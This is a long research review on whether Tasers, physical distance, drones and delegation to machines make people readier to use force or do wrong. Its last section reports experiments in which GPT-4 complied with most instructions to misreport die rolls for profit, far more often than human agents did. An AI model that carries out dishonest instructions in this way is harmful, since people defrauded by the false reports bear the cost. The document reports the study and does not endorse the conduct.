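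Patrol officers' total number of force incidents probably returned to roughly its level before the rollout. By then, they had 0.24 more Taser incidents a month than before, nearly offset by 0.20 fewer incidents of other kinds.

The drop in Taser use in 2012 is also a rough test of whether the earlier shocks had replaced other force. When patrol officers cut back on Tasers, their use of other force also fell, from 2.57 to 2.37. This suggests that many of the shocks in the first two and a half years had not been substitutes for other force. Sergeants, however, went back to other weapons, which suggests that their earlier shocks had been substitutes. Perhaps sergeants had been using the Taser more selectively, but we can't confirm that from the reports.

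### A trial in the City of London

Police in the City of London, London's financial district, ran the only large randomized trial of Tasers on patrol. Between June 2016 and June 2017, researchers led by University of Cambridge criminologists randomly chose 400 frontline shifts to include an officer with a Taser and compared them with 400 shifts without one. The university reported 5,981 incidents during these shifts.

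Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019), in *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, report that officers carrying Tasers used force 48 percent more often than officers on shifts without Tasers. Officers who worked alongside them but had no Taser used force 19 percent more often. Across everyone on duty, the increase was 23 percent.

Almost none of this extra force involved the Taser. Officers drew it nine times in the year and fired it twice. The increase must have been in ordinary kinds of force, which in British police records include restraint, handcuffing and irritant spray.

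That doesn't fit the idea that officers use Tasers more because a shock is quick and safe. If they did, the records should show those shocks. The idea also doesn't explain why colleagues without Tasers used more force. Barak Ariel, the lead researcher, thinks the sight of the Taser provoked people. Psychologists call this the weapons effect, after a 1967 experiment in which Leonard Berkowitz had volunteers give electric shocks while there was a rifle in the room. On this account, a man who sees the Taser becomes hostile and resists, and the nearest officer, with or without a Taser, has to restrain him.

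Provocation explains the pattern better than the ease of using a Taser does, but the direct evidence for it is weak. The researchers stress that assaults on officers doubled, but the increase was from three to six. If nine assaults were divided at random between two equal sets of shifts, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. Complaints against officers fell from nine to five, and suspects' injuries did not increase. Ariel takes this as a sign that the police were not starting the trouble.

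Officers may also have acted differently because they had a Taser to fall back on. An officer who knows that a colleague can stop a fight at any moment may be readier to grab an arm. If so, the Taser would make other kinds of force easier to use, even if it stays in its holster. Ariel concedes that the trial doesn't show how anyone made these decisions. He recommends hiding the Taser from view, which would also be a good test of the two explanations. Concealment should remove most of the increase if the provocation account is correct, but make little difference if officers are bolder.

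The researchers randomized shifts, but not which officers carried Tasers. The carriers may have already been more assertive, or dispatchers may have sent them to the most dangerous calls. This affects the 48 percent figure, which compares carriers with all officers on the other shifts. The force-wide 23 percent figure is more reliable because it compares all officers across the randomized shifts, regardless of who carried a Taser.

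The result also shouldn't be applied to Chicago, because most British patrol officers have no gun, so a Taser may be the most threatening thing they carry. A Chicago officer already has a visible pistol, so adding a Taser probably changes little for the person being arrested.

### Whether Tasers replaced guns

Chicago patrol officers had 0.05 firearm incidents per 100 officers a month before the rollout, 0.07 in the next period and 0.05 in the last. Ba and Grogger estimate a slight rise and then a slight fall, neither statistically significant. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (Ba and Grogger, 2019), a shorter follow-up on the same policy change, again found a large increase in Taser use and no decrease in gun use.

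This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because police rarely fire their guns. Chicago had 733 firearm incidents in 11 years, or about 67 a year. The slight fall in the last period amounts to about a third fewer firearm incidents, but the margin of error runs from a fall of four-fifths or more to a rise of about a fifth. Tasers could therefore have prevented many shootings in Chicago without the study detecting it. Every earlier study had far fewer incidents. Bruce Taylor and colleagues compared agencies with and without Tasers and also found no significant effect on shootings, but they seem to have had only about 100 firearm incidents. The Washington State Patrol had 13 in three years.

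A training exercise in Las Vegas gave a much more encouraging result. William Sousa and colleagues put 64 officers through staged encounters, giving half of them a Taser in addition to their usual weapons. When the role-player posed a potentially lethal threat, 17 of the 32 officers without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 of the 32 who had Tasers. At lower levels of resistance, nobody in either group did. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and the researchers assigned the Tasers at random, so the Tasers must have caused it. But the officers knew that nobody could die. They might be less willing to try a Taser on a real attacker, because a miss could leave them no time to use another weapon.

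Two of the averted shootings that officers described to Sierra-Arévalo suggest why a Taser may replace fewer shootings on the street. In one, a young man with a knife walked towards an officer's car, shouting at the police to kill him. The officer aimed his pistol, but then a van carrying a woman and her 13-year-old daughter stopped directly behind the man. The officer took his finger off the trigger and told the officer beside him to switch to a Taser, which worked. In the case of the man with the wallet, a partner also fired the Taser while the first officer kept his gun ready. Both cases needed at least two officers. An officer who arrives alone has to choose between the weapons and may not dare to choose the Taser.

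Officers may also overestimate how often they would have shot someone without a Taser. One officer interviewed by Sierra-Arévalo had no Taser when an 18-year-old a few feet away picked up a knife and demanded to be killed. The officer pointed his gun at the teenager's chest and believed he was about to have to fire. Then the teenager's older sister arrived and talked to her brother until he put the knife down. If the officer had been carrying a Taser, he would probably have used it, and he might have told Sierra-Arévalo that it had saved the boy's life, when in fact the boy's sister would have talked him into putting the knife down.

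A more recent study of legal limits on Tasers points towards substitution. UC Merced's *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (2024) reports that the political scientists Courtenay Monroe, Sophia Hatz and Kristine Eck found that changes in how restrictively American appeals courts treat Tasers were associated with more fatal police shootings. If officers use guns more when judges make Tasers legally risky, then at least some Taser use replaces shootings. That would be consistent with the Chicago findings, which do not rule out a large effect on shootings.

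### Injuries per incident and in total

After the Chicago rollout, the share of patrol officers' force incidents in which at least one officer got hurt fell from 32 percent to 25 percent, a drop of more than a fifth. The number of incidents with an injured officer fell by only 7 percent in the first period, from 0.83 to 0.77 per 100 officers a month. The share fell more than the number partly because officers were now reporting more incidents, many of them Taser incidents in which an officer was unlikely to get hurt.

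The number fell further after 2012, to 0.67, about a fifth below where it started. The difference-in-differences estimate for that period is also clearly negative. Because the raw figure fell too, this result doesn't depend on the sergeants the way the estimate for total force does. The Chicago data support a reduction in officer injuries better than any other benefit claimed for the Taser.

Subjects did not benefit in the same way. They were injured in about a quarter of patrol incidents throughout. The number of incidents with an injured subject rose from 0.68 to 0.78 per 100 officers a month while Taser use was at its peak, then fell to 0.65. Neither change was statistically significant once Ba and Grogger took the sergeants into account. These counts come from officers' own reports and seem to leave out dart punctures. They also leave out pain, so a man who collapses screaming but has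 no wound counts as uninjured.

The racial make-up of subjects barely changed. At least one subject was Black in 74 percent of patrol officers' incidents before the rollout and 75 percent afterwards.

Research elsewhere is mixed but leans towards fewer injuries to officers. Most studies of individual incidents find that Tasers reduce injuries to both officers and the people they arrest. In Washington State, officers got hurt less often, but the results for the people they arrested were inconsistent. In Richland County, South Carolina, researchers found no link between Tasers and injuries to either group. Sierra-Arévalo also cites a study by Eugene Paoline and colleagues in which officers who used only a Taser were less likely to get hurt, while those who combined it with other force were more likely to. The second group probably includes many officers whose Taser failed and who then had to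 fight someone they had just angered, and studies that count only successful shocks would miss these officers.

### Which officers carry the weapon

Department-wide totals may hide large differences between officers. *Taser Devices* (Podratsky 2022), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, followed 18 large American police departments from 2000 to 2019 and separated those that gave Tasers to selected officers from those that gave them to every patrol officer. Issuing Tasers to selected officers was associated with 38 percent fewer injuries to officers from unarmed attackers. When every patrol officer had one, there were 7 percent more of these injuries than with no Tasers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

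Podratsky counted injuries per head of population, so the figures include any change in how often officers got into fights and don't show how much force officers used. Departments may also have decided to equip everyone because attacks on officers were increasing, in which case the resulting injuries would be wrongly attributed to Tasers. The result for departments that equipped every officer also conflicts with the one from Chicago, where officers' injuries fell after Tasers reached patrol cars. It would still make sense if Tasers went first to experienced officers or tactical teams who used them sparingly, and later to officers who used them more readily.

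The veterans whom Sierra-Arévalo interviewed and accompanied had a similar view of their junior colleagues. "These kids coming out of the academy love taseing people," a sergeant told him. "We used to use our hands." Another veteran learned to use the Taser in a six-hour course late in his career, whereas recruits now practise with it from the start.

Sierra-Arévalo watched body-camera footage of three rookies who followed a disturbed man into a convenience store and asked him for identification. When he refused to put his hands behind his back and moved towards the door, one of them fired a Taser at him three times, but the darts caught in his coat. A second officer also fired without effect, while the man cried and tried to hide behind the cardboard displays. The third used pepper spray, and then they restrained him by hand. A sergeant who reviewed such incidents had asked a new officer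 why he hadn't just grabbed the person, and the officer answered that it "would've put me more at risk."

That is close to Ba and Grogger's model of the officer's choice, with little or no weight given to the other person's injury. It also shows that officers often use the shock in place of a hold. The sergeant thought the rookies should have tried to calm the man down first, but if they had to use force, she would have preferred a hold. By her account, the Taser made the force worse, whether or not it added to the number of incidents.

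Another rookie was looking for a suspect called Daniel and shouted the name at a young man in a front yard. The man looked up, backed away and ran. The officer chased him, fired his Taser twice and tackled him. The man's name was Damarcus. He had schizophrenia and autism, and he had done nothing wrong. Under the department's policy, running away did not by itself justify using the weapon. Without a Taser, the officer would presumably still have chased and tackled him, so the Taser added two attempted shocks but not another incident.

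Stories like these can't establish how common early use is. Sierra-Arévalo did 108 interviews in three big-city departments and does not claim they are typical, and older officers' complaints about younger ones may reflect a tendency found in most professions. But the interviews do show that officers in the same departments both substitute Tasers for guns and use them when less force would do, which a single average effect would hide.

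### Official counts since 2018

Since 2017, police in England and Wales have had to record every use of force, including when an officer draws a Taser, aims it or puts its red dot on somebody without firing. According to the Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025), recorded uses of Tasers doubled between the year ending March 2018 and the year ending March 2021, an increase of about 17,500. The Home Office attributes this to more trained officers, more available Tasers and better recording. The number has stayed level since then and was 33,421 in the year ending March 2025.

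Officers discharged the weapon in 2,557 of those cases, or 8 percent of the ones with enough detail to tell. For every shock, officers reported only threatening one about 12 times. That ratio gives some idea of how much "hidden" use an agency misses if it counts only discharges. One of Sierra-Arévalo's officers said he had used the red dot "tons of times."

Hardly any of these shocks can have replaced shootings. Only four of that year's use-of-force reports involved an officer firing a gun. Even if British police would have shot ten times as many people without Tasers, the extra shootings would account for only a tiny share of the shocks. If Tasers are replacing other kinds of force in Britain, they must mainly be replacing batons, spray, dogs and hands. Some of the situations were certainly serious, since 65 percent of reports involving a Taser or another less-lethal weapon mentioned that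 the person had a weapon.

Total reports of force in England and Wales rose by 9 percent in the year to March 2025, to 812,449, while Taser reports barely changed. The Home Office thinks most of the rise was due to better recording, for instance of routine handcuffing. Arrests also rose, by 5 percent. *Use of Force by the Police in Northern Ireland* (2026), from the Police Service of Northern Ireland, shows total uses of force rising by 20 percent, to 22,827, in the year to March 2026, while officers used Tasers less than the year before.

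Neither set of figures shows that Tasers raised or lowered the total amount of force in recent years. Tasers were already widespread when these years began, so the figures show little about what happens when officers first get them. The English figures for 2018 to 2021 do cover an expansion of Tasers, but recording was improving at the same time, and there was no comparable group of officers without Tasers.

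### The effect on total harm

Together, the studies give good evidence that ordinary patrol officers use Tasers a great deal when they first get them, and moderate evidence that this increases the total amount of force for a while. The best estimate is a 10 percent increase over two and a half years in one city. There is no good evidence of a lasting increase. The London trial found a larger effect, but apparently through a different mechanism that would not work if nobody saw the weapon.

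Whether the early rise in Chicago did more harm than good depends on what the Tasers replaced. Of every 100 extra Taser incidents, about 53 were additional and 47 replaced other force, so total harm rose unless the replaced force was, on average, more than about twice as harmful as the Taser. That seems unlikely for the people being arrested, because the incidents that became less common mostly involved holds and pepper spray, and in Chicago's reports intermediate force injured subjects less often than Tasers did. If Tasers replaced even a few shootings, the conclusion could reverse, because one death outweighs a very large number of shocks. The Chicago data are too limited to rule out that possibility.

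The balance is better for officers, since the Taser spared some of them a fistfight. During the first period, incidents with an injured officer became slightly less common, and incidents with an injured subject became more common by about the same amount. Either change could be chance, but together they are what one would expect when the officer decides whether a shock is worth it and someone else receives it.

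The later figures are evidence against the view that the weapon itself determines how often officers use it. After 2012 Chicago's patrol officers used Tasers half as often, even though they still had them in their cars and a shock was presumably still faster than arguing and safer than fighting. The near one-for-one exchange that followed supports the substitution view, but only for a department that had just retrained its officers and replaced its weapons, not for the same department two years earlier.

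## Does being far away and out of danger make people readier to use force?

An officer who fires a Taser is a little further from the suspect and safer than one who wrestles him, so we can't tell from police records whether distance or safety matters. The two usually come together in war as well. A drone pilot in Nevada is thousands of miles from a target who can't shoot back. But Alston's worry about a "PlayStation" mentality is only about distance, while Kaag and Kreps's worry about low-risk wars is only about safety. Psychologists have studied distance in laboratories, where nobody is in danger, and political scientists have studied safety, mostly by asking people to imagine a war.

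### Milgram's learners, near and far

The best-known evidence on distance comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who in 1961 and 1962 recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of memory. Each volunteer, as the "teacher", had to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) reported that 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the last of the 30 switches, marked 450 volts.

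He went on to run more than 20 versions, changing where people sat and who decided what. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his handwritten records at Yale University. These are the versions that say most about distance, with 40 volunteers in each:

| Version | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, no cries | 26 |
| Learner in the next room, cries out | 25 |
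| Learner in the same room | 16 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 |
| Learner in the next room, someone else gives the shocks | 37 |
| Learner in the next room, experimenter leaves | 9 |
| Learner in the next room, teacher chooses the voltage | 1 |

The number of volunteer teachers who went to the end fell from 25 to 12 as the learner moved from the next room to within arm's reach. The teachers were equally safe in all of these versions, so safety can't explain the fall. The learner's cries made almost no difference, though. When he screamed through the wall, 25 teachers went to the end, compared with 26 when he did not cry out.

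Compliance was highest when the volunteer only read out the questions and a second "teacher", also an actor, gave the shocks. This is weaker evidence about delegation than it looks, because the volunteer had not told anyone to shock the learner. He only had to keep doing his own part, and the other man's willingness may also have reassured him. He was more like a clerk in one of the killing routines Kelman described, in which the work was divided up, than like someone who gives an order. Experiments in which people tell a machine to cheat test that second role more directly.

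In the last row of the table, the experimenter let teachers choose the voltage, and only one in 40 went to the maximum, even though the learner was still behind a wall. So the wall seems to have made it easier to obey an order to hurt someone, without making many people want to. Distance from the experimenter made people less likely to obey. Only nine went to the end when he left the room and gave the teacher a telephone number to reach him. If the same holds outside the laboratory, remote weapons are most likely to increase the use of force where a commander or supervisor is pressing for it.

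Haslam and colleagues also pooled data on 740 volunteers from 21 versions to separate the effects of 14 features that Milgram had varied. Eight had an effect of their own, including how close the learner was and whether someone else gave the shocks. Their estimates imply that having someone else give the shocks multiplied the odds of going to the end by about nine. But only one group of 40 had someone else give the shocks, and only one group held the learner's hand. Pooling these groups with hundreds of people who sat in the next room from the learner adds little evidence about distance.

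### Did the volunteers believe it?

Milgram ran the versions of his experiment one after another over nine months, inventing new ones as he went, so the groups may have differed in ways nobody recorded. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often pressed people harder than the published script allowed. The most serious criticism is that many volunteers may have guessed that the shocks were fake.

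Gina Perry, a historian of science who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*, and three colleagues studied 656 questionnaires that volunteers had filled in after Milgram's experiments. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that those who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to refuse to go on. The abstract of the team's paper, *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reports that volunteers who fully believed this gave weaker shocks on average in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment.

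Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris disagree in *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, published in Scientific American. They write that most volunteers said they had believed the shocks were real, and that those who obeyed and those who disobeyed reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why people who knew it was a trick would have been so visibly distressed, and count 20 replications around the world that resemble the original to varying degrees.

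The dispute matters for the question of distance, though neither side was mainly asking about it. It is easier to doubt that a man is suffering when he is behind a wall than when you are holding his hand. Some volunteers in the next-room versions may have continued because they didn't think they were hurting anyone. If so, the figures exaggerate how much distance weakens people's reluctance to do harm. But distance could also make people readier to do harm outside the laboratory, partly by letting them doubt that they are causing it. An official who never sees the people on a list may find it easy to believe that nothing very bad happens to them, though a drone pilot who has just fired a missile can't believe that about the people it hits.

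Recordings of the sessions suggest that some volunteers also tried to shut the learner out. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's study of 136 tapes from four versions close to the standard one. Volunteers who went to the end broke the rules of the memory test in 48.4 percent of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6 percent for those who eventually quit. Most often, they read the next question aloud while the learner was screaming, so he could not hear it. Kaposi and Sumeghy think the supposed scientific purpose had collapsed by then, and that the experimenter's silence about the broken rules helped to trap people. The tapes can't show why the volunteers talked over the screams, but they may have done it to distance themselves from the learner by not listening.

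SWPS University's *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* describes how Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb tested distance again with a better design. They randomly assigned 160 people to four room arrangements, with 20 women and 20 men in each. For ethical reasons, they stopped at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts. When the learner was elsewhere, 70 of 80 people obeyed every instruction, compared with 57 of 80 when he was in the room. The difference was 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 29.

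Random assignment makes this the most reliable evidence that distance from a victim increases obedience. The effect is smaller than in Milgram's series, perhaps because the experiment stopped at 150 volts, so people who would have refused later were counted as fully obedient. Obedience was also about 12 points higher when the experimenter was in the room. It was highest with the experimenter beside the participant and the learner out of sight, which is roughly a drone crew's situation.

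### Ladybugs on a screen

Participants in Milgram's experiments were following orders. The psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues studied whether distance also changes how much killing people choose to do. They used ladybugs "because everyone likes ladybugs", he told CSUN Today (*It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance*, 2017).

Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes an experiment in which researchers told 317 students that they were testing a machine for grinding up insects. Each student had ten ladybugs, had to kill at least two, and could stop at any point after that. Some sat two feet from the machine, and the others operated it over a video link. The machine was fake, and no ladybugs died. Students on the video link chose to kill more ladybugs, but it made no significant difference whether the researchers said the machine was nearby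 or on the other side of the country. The effect apparently came from watching through a screen instead of being in the room.

Rutchick's laboratory has since repeated the experiment with less clear results. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, randomly assigned students to sit beside the machine or watch it on a screen in another room. They analysed 205 students, after excluding ten who had seen through the trick. Those watching on a screen killed an average of 7.0 ladybugs and those beside the machine 6.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary), with a margin of error from a slight decrease to an increase of 0.46.

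The 2017 result could still be correct. Katz and colleagues chose their sample to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and an experiment of that size would miss a true effect of 0.18 about three times in four. But their result does mean that any effect on the number killed is probably modest.

The effect on feelings was clearer. On a nine-point scale of negative emotion, students using the screen averaged 5.1 and those beside the machine 5.9, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that remoteness dulls unpleasant feelings, and that people with duller feelings kill more. Students who felt worse did kill fewer ladybugs, but all the students rated their feelings after they had finished. Some may have stopped early because they felt bad, while others who had killed all ten may have told themselves it wasn't so terrible.

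The researchers also tested whether the students on the screen felt differently because they thought about the task more abstractly, placed more weight on its benefits, or found it less vivid. None of these differed significantly between the groups, but the students on the screen did feel further away.

Katz and colleagues themselves raise the objection that killing an insect is nothing like killing a person. Even a student who dislikes killing ladybugs has no law, training or fear of revenge to consider, and nobody resists. The ladybug experiments show that a screen can make an unpleasant act feel less unpleasant, but they give no reason to expect a police officer to fire sooner from 45 feet than from 25, because at both distances the officer is physically present and can see the person fall.

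An experiment with human figures found even less change in what people did. Petras, ten Oever and Jansma (2016), in *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, had 15 volunteers shoot soldiers and spare civilians in a simulated desert. The figures appeared about two metres away in some rounds and were seen from above in others. Electrodes on the scalp recorded signs of lower arousal and attention in the distant view. Another 15 people, who only had to spot the soldiers, did not show this effect, so it seems to be related to shooting. But the players took about 0.55 seconds to fire from either view and made equally few mistakes. The researchers had also expected a brain signal linked to conflict between possible responses to be stronger specifically when people shot at close range, but it didn't follow that pattern. The players were told whom to shoot, so the experiment could not have detected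 a greater willingness to kill.

### Drone crews who watch for days

A drone pilot is further away than any of Milgram's teachers, but may see the target much better. Before a strike, a crew may watch a man for days and learn when he gets up, who visits him and which children are his. Katz and colleagues say that such long surveillance might change how an operator sees the enemy, and that nobody knows how it interacts with remoteness. For *Not so remote drone warfare*, Jeangène Vilmer (2021) interviewed French drone crews and concluded that their kind of war is "not so distant" and "not so indifferent".

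When Milgram ran a version of his experiment in which the learner was a friend or relative of the teacher, only three of 20 teachers went to 450 volts, although the learner was in the next room. Knowing the victim may therefore matter more than where he is. But watching a stranger through a camera does not make a pilot his friend, and the pilot may see him bury a roadside bomb. Surveillance could make killing harder or easier, depending on what the crew sees.

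Mental health figures suggest that remote killing is easier on the person who does it. Petras and colleagues cite a US Air Force study in which 4 percent of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder. Estimates for veterans of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan were between 12 and 17 percent. The drone operators' rate might be lower because they were far from their victims or because nobody was shooting at them, and the figures don't show which. Someone who suffers less afterwards was also not necessarily readier to fire. Crews usually receive their targets from others, so the number of strikes may depend more on the people or software choosing the targets than on the crew.

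### Safer soldiers and public opinion

Kaag and Kreps expect safety to affect the use of force mainly through voters, who are far away and safe in any case, so this effect doesn't depend on how the operator feels. Survey experiments suit this question fairly well because researchers can describe the same military operation to everyone, randomly vary the weapon, and compare support.

In experiments of this kind, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans supported attacks by drones more than attacks by ground troops. That fits the moral hazard argument, but people may also dislike an operation with ground troops because it sounds bigger, longer and more expensive. Comparing a drone with a piloted bomber on the same mission would better isolate the effect of the pilot's safety.

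Some critics believe that drones also win support by making their targets seem less than human. Lushenko (2025) says in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* that researchers had asserted this without testing it. In earlier surveys, he and his colleagues had varied the skin colour, location and sex of the people targeted by American drones, and found that none of these raised support much. Support was highest among respondents who were told none of these details. Lushenko thinks this may mean the public is more comfortable with strikes on people it knows little about. If so, a government could gain support by saying less about its targets, whichever weapon it used.

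Answering a survey is very different from deciding to attack, because respondents don't have to order the strike, explain it to allies or deal with the enemy's response. Leaders may also go to war without public support, or decline to when they have it. The surveys can show that safer weapons remove one political obstacle, but not how often that obstacle has stopped a government from attacking.

### When robots would make war more likely

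*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) deals with both governments and the public. It is a doctoral dissertation, submitted in August 2023 and published in July 2026 by RAND, an American research organisation. It uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does, to model two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving an attacker's chance of success, making the war less expensive, or increasing the political benefits of fighting.

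A much simpler calculation than the dissertation's shows how this works. Suppose a government attacks only if

*chance of success × value of winning + political benefit − cost of fighting > 0*

Suppose winning a war is worth 100 to a government, the chance of success is 40 percent, the political benefit is 5 and the cost is 50. The expected value of attacking is 0.4 × 100 + 5 − 50 = −5, so the government stays at peace. If robots reduce the cost to 42, the value rises to +3 and it attacks. But if the defender also buys robots and they cut the attacker's chance of success to 30 percent, the value falls to 30 + 5 − 42 = −7, and the government stays at peace even though the cost of war has fallen.

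This is one reason none of the three effects is guaranteed. It also helps explain the dissertation's advice that the United States use technology to improve its own chances of winning and to make mobilising cheaper. Rivals would then be more likely to believe that the United States would defend the third country. According to the dissertation, merely making war less expensive to fight would deter them less.

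The model doesn't isolate the effect of keeping soldiers safe. A more accurate missile would also improve the chance of success, even if its crew were in as much danger as before. Soldiers' safety would probably affect the political term, since a government that lost fewer soldiers would face less blame at home.

In the dissertation's survey of Russians, the use of robots had no significant effect on support for a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. This counts against the idea that robots automatically make war popular, but the survey tested only one scenario in one country, where people may be wary of telling a pollster what they think about a war. The survey could also have missed a small effect. Walsh and Schulzke's participants, by contrast, were Americans, whose government faces competitive elections.

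### Losing a drone instead of a pilot

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, in *Wargame of Drones*, argues that drones lead countries to use force more often but make crises less likely to escalate. He tested this in war games where teams of national security professionals decided how the United States should respond after an enemy shot down one of its aircraft. As he explains in War on the Rocks, he gave the teams almost identical situations, but told some that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew.

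No team that lost a drone proposed a retaliatory strike, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk he gave there. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) gives two explanations from his work. Losing a drone makes people less angry and gives them less reason to want to weaken the enemy's forces.

A war game produces one decision per team, regardless of the team's size, so even this clear split rests on few observations. The players also knew that no real pilot had died. That probably weakened their anger, so a real death might produce an even larger difference. Real leaders face pressures that the players did not, such as having to answer questions from the press.

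Actual incidents suggest the same. The World reports that Turkey shot down a Russian drone in 2015 and a crewed Russian plane a month later. Russia did nothing about the drone but launched retaliatory airstrikes after losing the plane. The comparison is imperfect because Russia had denied that the drone was its own, which would have made it hard to retaliate. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a planned retaliatory strike.

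These results support the substitution view. In the war games, the drone prevented force because nobody was inside it, not because of its accuracy or its operator's freedom to wait. The same could be true of a police robot, since nobody needs to shoot a man in self-defence if he attacks the robot with a knife.

But the war games tested only half of Lin-Greenberg's argument, because every game began after an aircraft had been shot down and the players never had to decide whether to send it. In the talk at Boston University, he predicted more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. If drones doubled the number of confrontations, total harm would fall only if the average confrontation caused less than half as much harm. If a country doesn't retaliate when its drone is shot down, the enemy may also come to expect no retaliation and have less reason to leave the next drone alone.

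## Do people ask machines to do wrong they would not do themselves?

In the experiments on distance, most people did the harmful act themselves, even if through a wall or a screen. Many uses of AI also involve delegation, in which a principal gives an instruction and the software carries it out. Economists first studied delegation between people. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which principals could share money with another participant. Over repeated rounds, they either decided how much to give or hired agents to decide for them. The recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

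People usually hire an agent because the agent is better at the job. Hamman and colleagues suggest that they also do it to avoid direct responsibility for being selfish. A principal who hires an agent known to be stingy can keep the money without personally refusing anyone.

### Cheating at dice through a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments to test whether machines have a similar effect. In most of them, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported each number, and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported a six every time earned 60. Researchers have used this task in hundreds of studies, and people's behaviour in it predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school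 and deceptive selling, even though the stakes are tiny.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had to leave the reporting to a simple computer program, and each instructed it in a different way.

| Who reports, and how | What a full cheat had to do | Honest participants | 95% confidence interval |
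|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter a six every time | About 95% | 90–98% |
| A program that follows explicit rules | Tell it to report a six for every possible roll | About 75% | 67–81% |
| A program trained on examples | Choose the examples in which every report is a six | About 50% | 43–60% |
| A program with a goal | Turn a dial to "maximize profit" | About 15% | 8–19% |

Most of the cheating with the dial was added use, since people who had to report for themselves hardly cheated at all.

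In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. Those who did were about as dishonest as in the first experiment. About half delegated whichever kind of program they were offered, although the researchers had expected more to do so when they could give vague instructions. In later experiments, 74 percent of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future. Many people cheated when they delegated, but they don't seem to have sought out a machine to cheat for them.

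The 15 percent figure partly reflects how the researchers counted. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been counted as honest 14 percent of the time. Some may have chosen a middle setting as a sensible compromise. But confusion can't explain the whole result. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could. That is more than a quarter of everyone who used it, whereas only 5 percent of the people who reported for themselves cheated at all. The result also held when the researchers relabelled the dial to run from not prioritising profit at all to fully prioritising it.

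### Why a vague instruction is easier to give

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how far each method makes people face their own dishonesty. Someone who sees a two and enters a six knows they have lied, and writing a rule that turns twos into sixes means spelling out the same lie. But a person who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to mention a false report, and can think of it as asking for a good result and leaving the details to the program. The researchers give the real example of a rent-setting program that was marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and allegedly ended up fixing prices illegally. A landlord could use it without asking anyone to join a cartel.

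Feeling less guilty may not be the only reason people cheat more when they delegate to a machine. Honesty fell from 95 to 75 percent even when people had to write explicit rules, a drop that the researchers had not expected and that vagueness can't explain. Setting a dishonest rule once may be easier than entering false numbers repeatedly. The researchers also asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern in the answers. The experiments therefore show that people cheat more when they can give vaguer instructions, but not that they do so because they feel less guilty.

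### Human agents refuse more often

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can take instructions in ordinary language, so researchers can give the same instruction to a person and a machine. For the next experiment, 390 people each wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a language model. They said that about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating. They did not ask the machine for significantly more cheating than they asked of the human.

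The fall from 95 to 15 percent came from comparing people who used a dial with people who acted for themselves. Neither group had a human agent, so the comparison can't show whether delegating to a machine, rather than to a person, caused the fall. People might have cheated just as much if they had used a dial to set a human agent's goal. The experiments by Hamman and colleagues suggest that human agents can provide the same cover.

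The researchers passed the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the principal wanted. Both followed honest instructions almost every time. When the principal wanted a six for every roll, GPT-4 complied in 93 percent of cases and the human agents in 42 percent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The gap remained when people received the instructions written for machines and GPT-4 received those written for people, so the wording doesn't explain it. Köbis and colleagues think people refuse because they have a moral aversion to lying, which machines lack and a small payment may not overcome.

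The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and wrote instructions for human and machine agents to declare it. The Red Cross received 35 percent of the declared income as tax. This time, people did ask machines to cheat slightly more. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and the human agent to declare 85 percent. The difference is statistically significant, but human raters who read the instructions did not notice it. The researchers point out that two percentage points would still be a lot of money to a tax authority.

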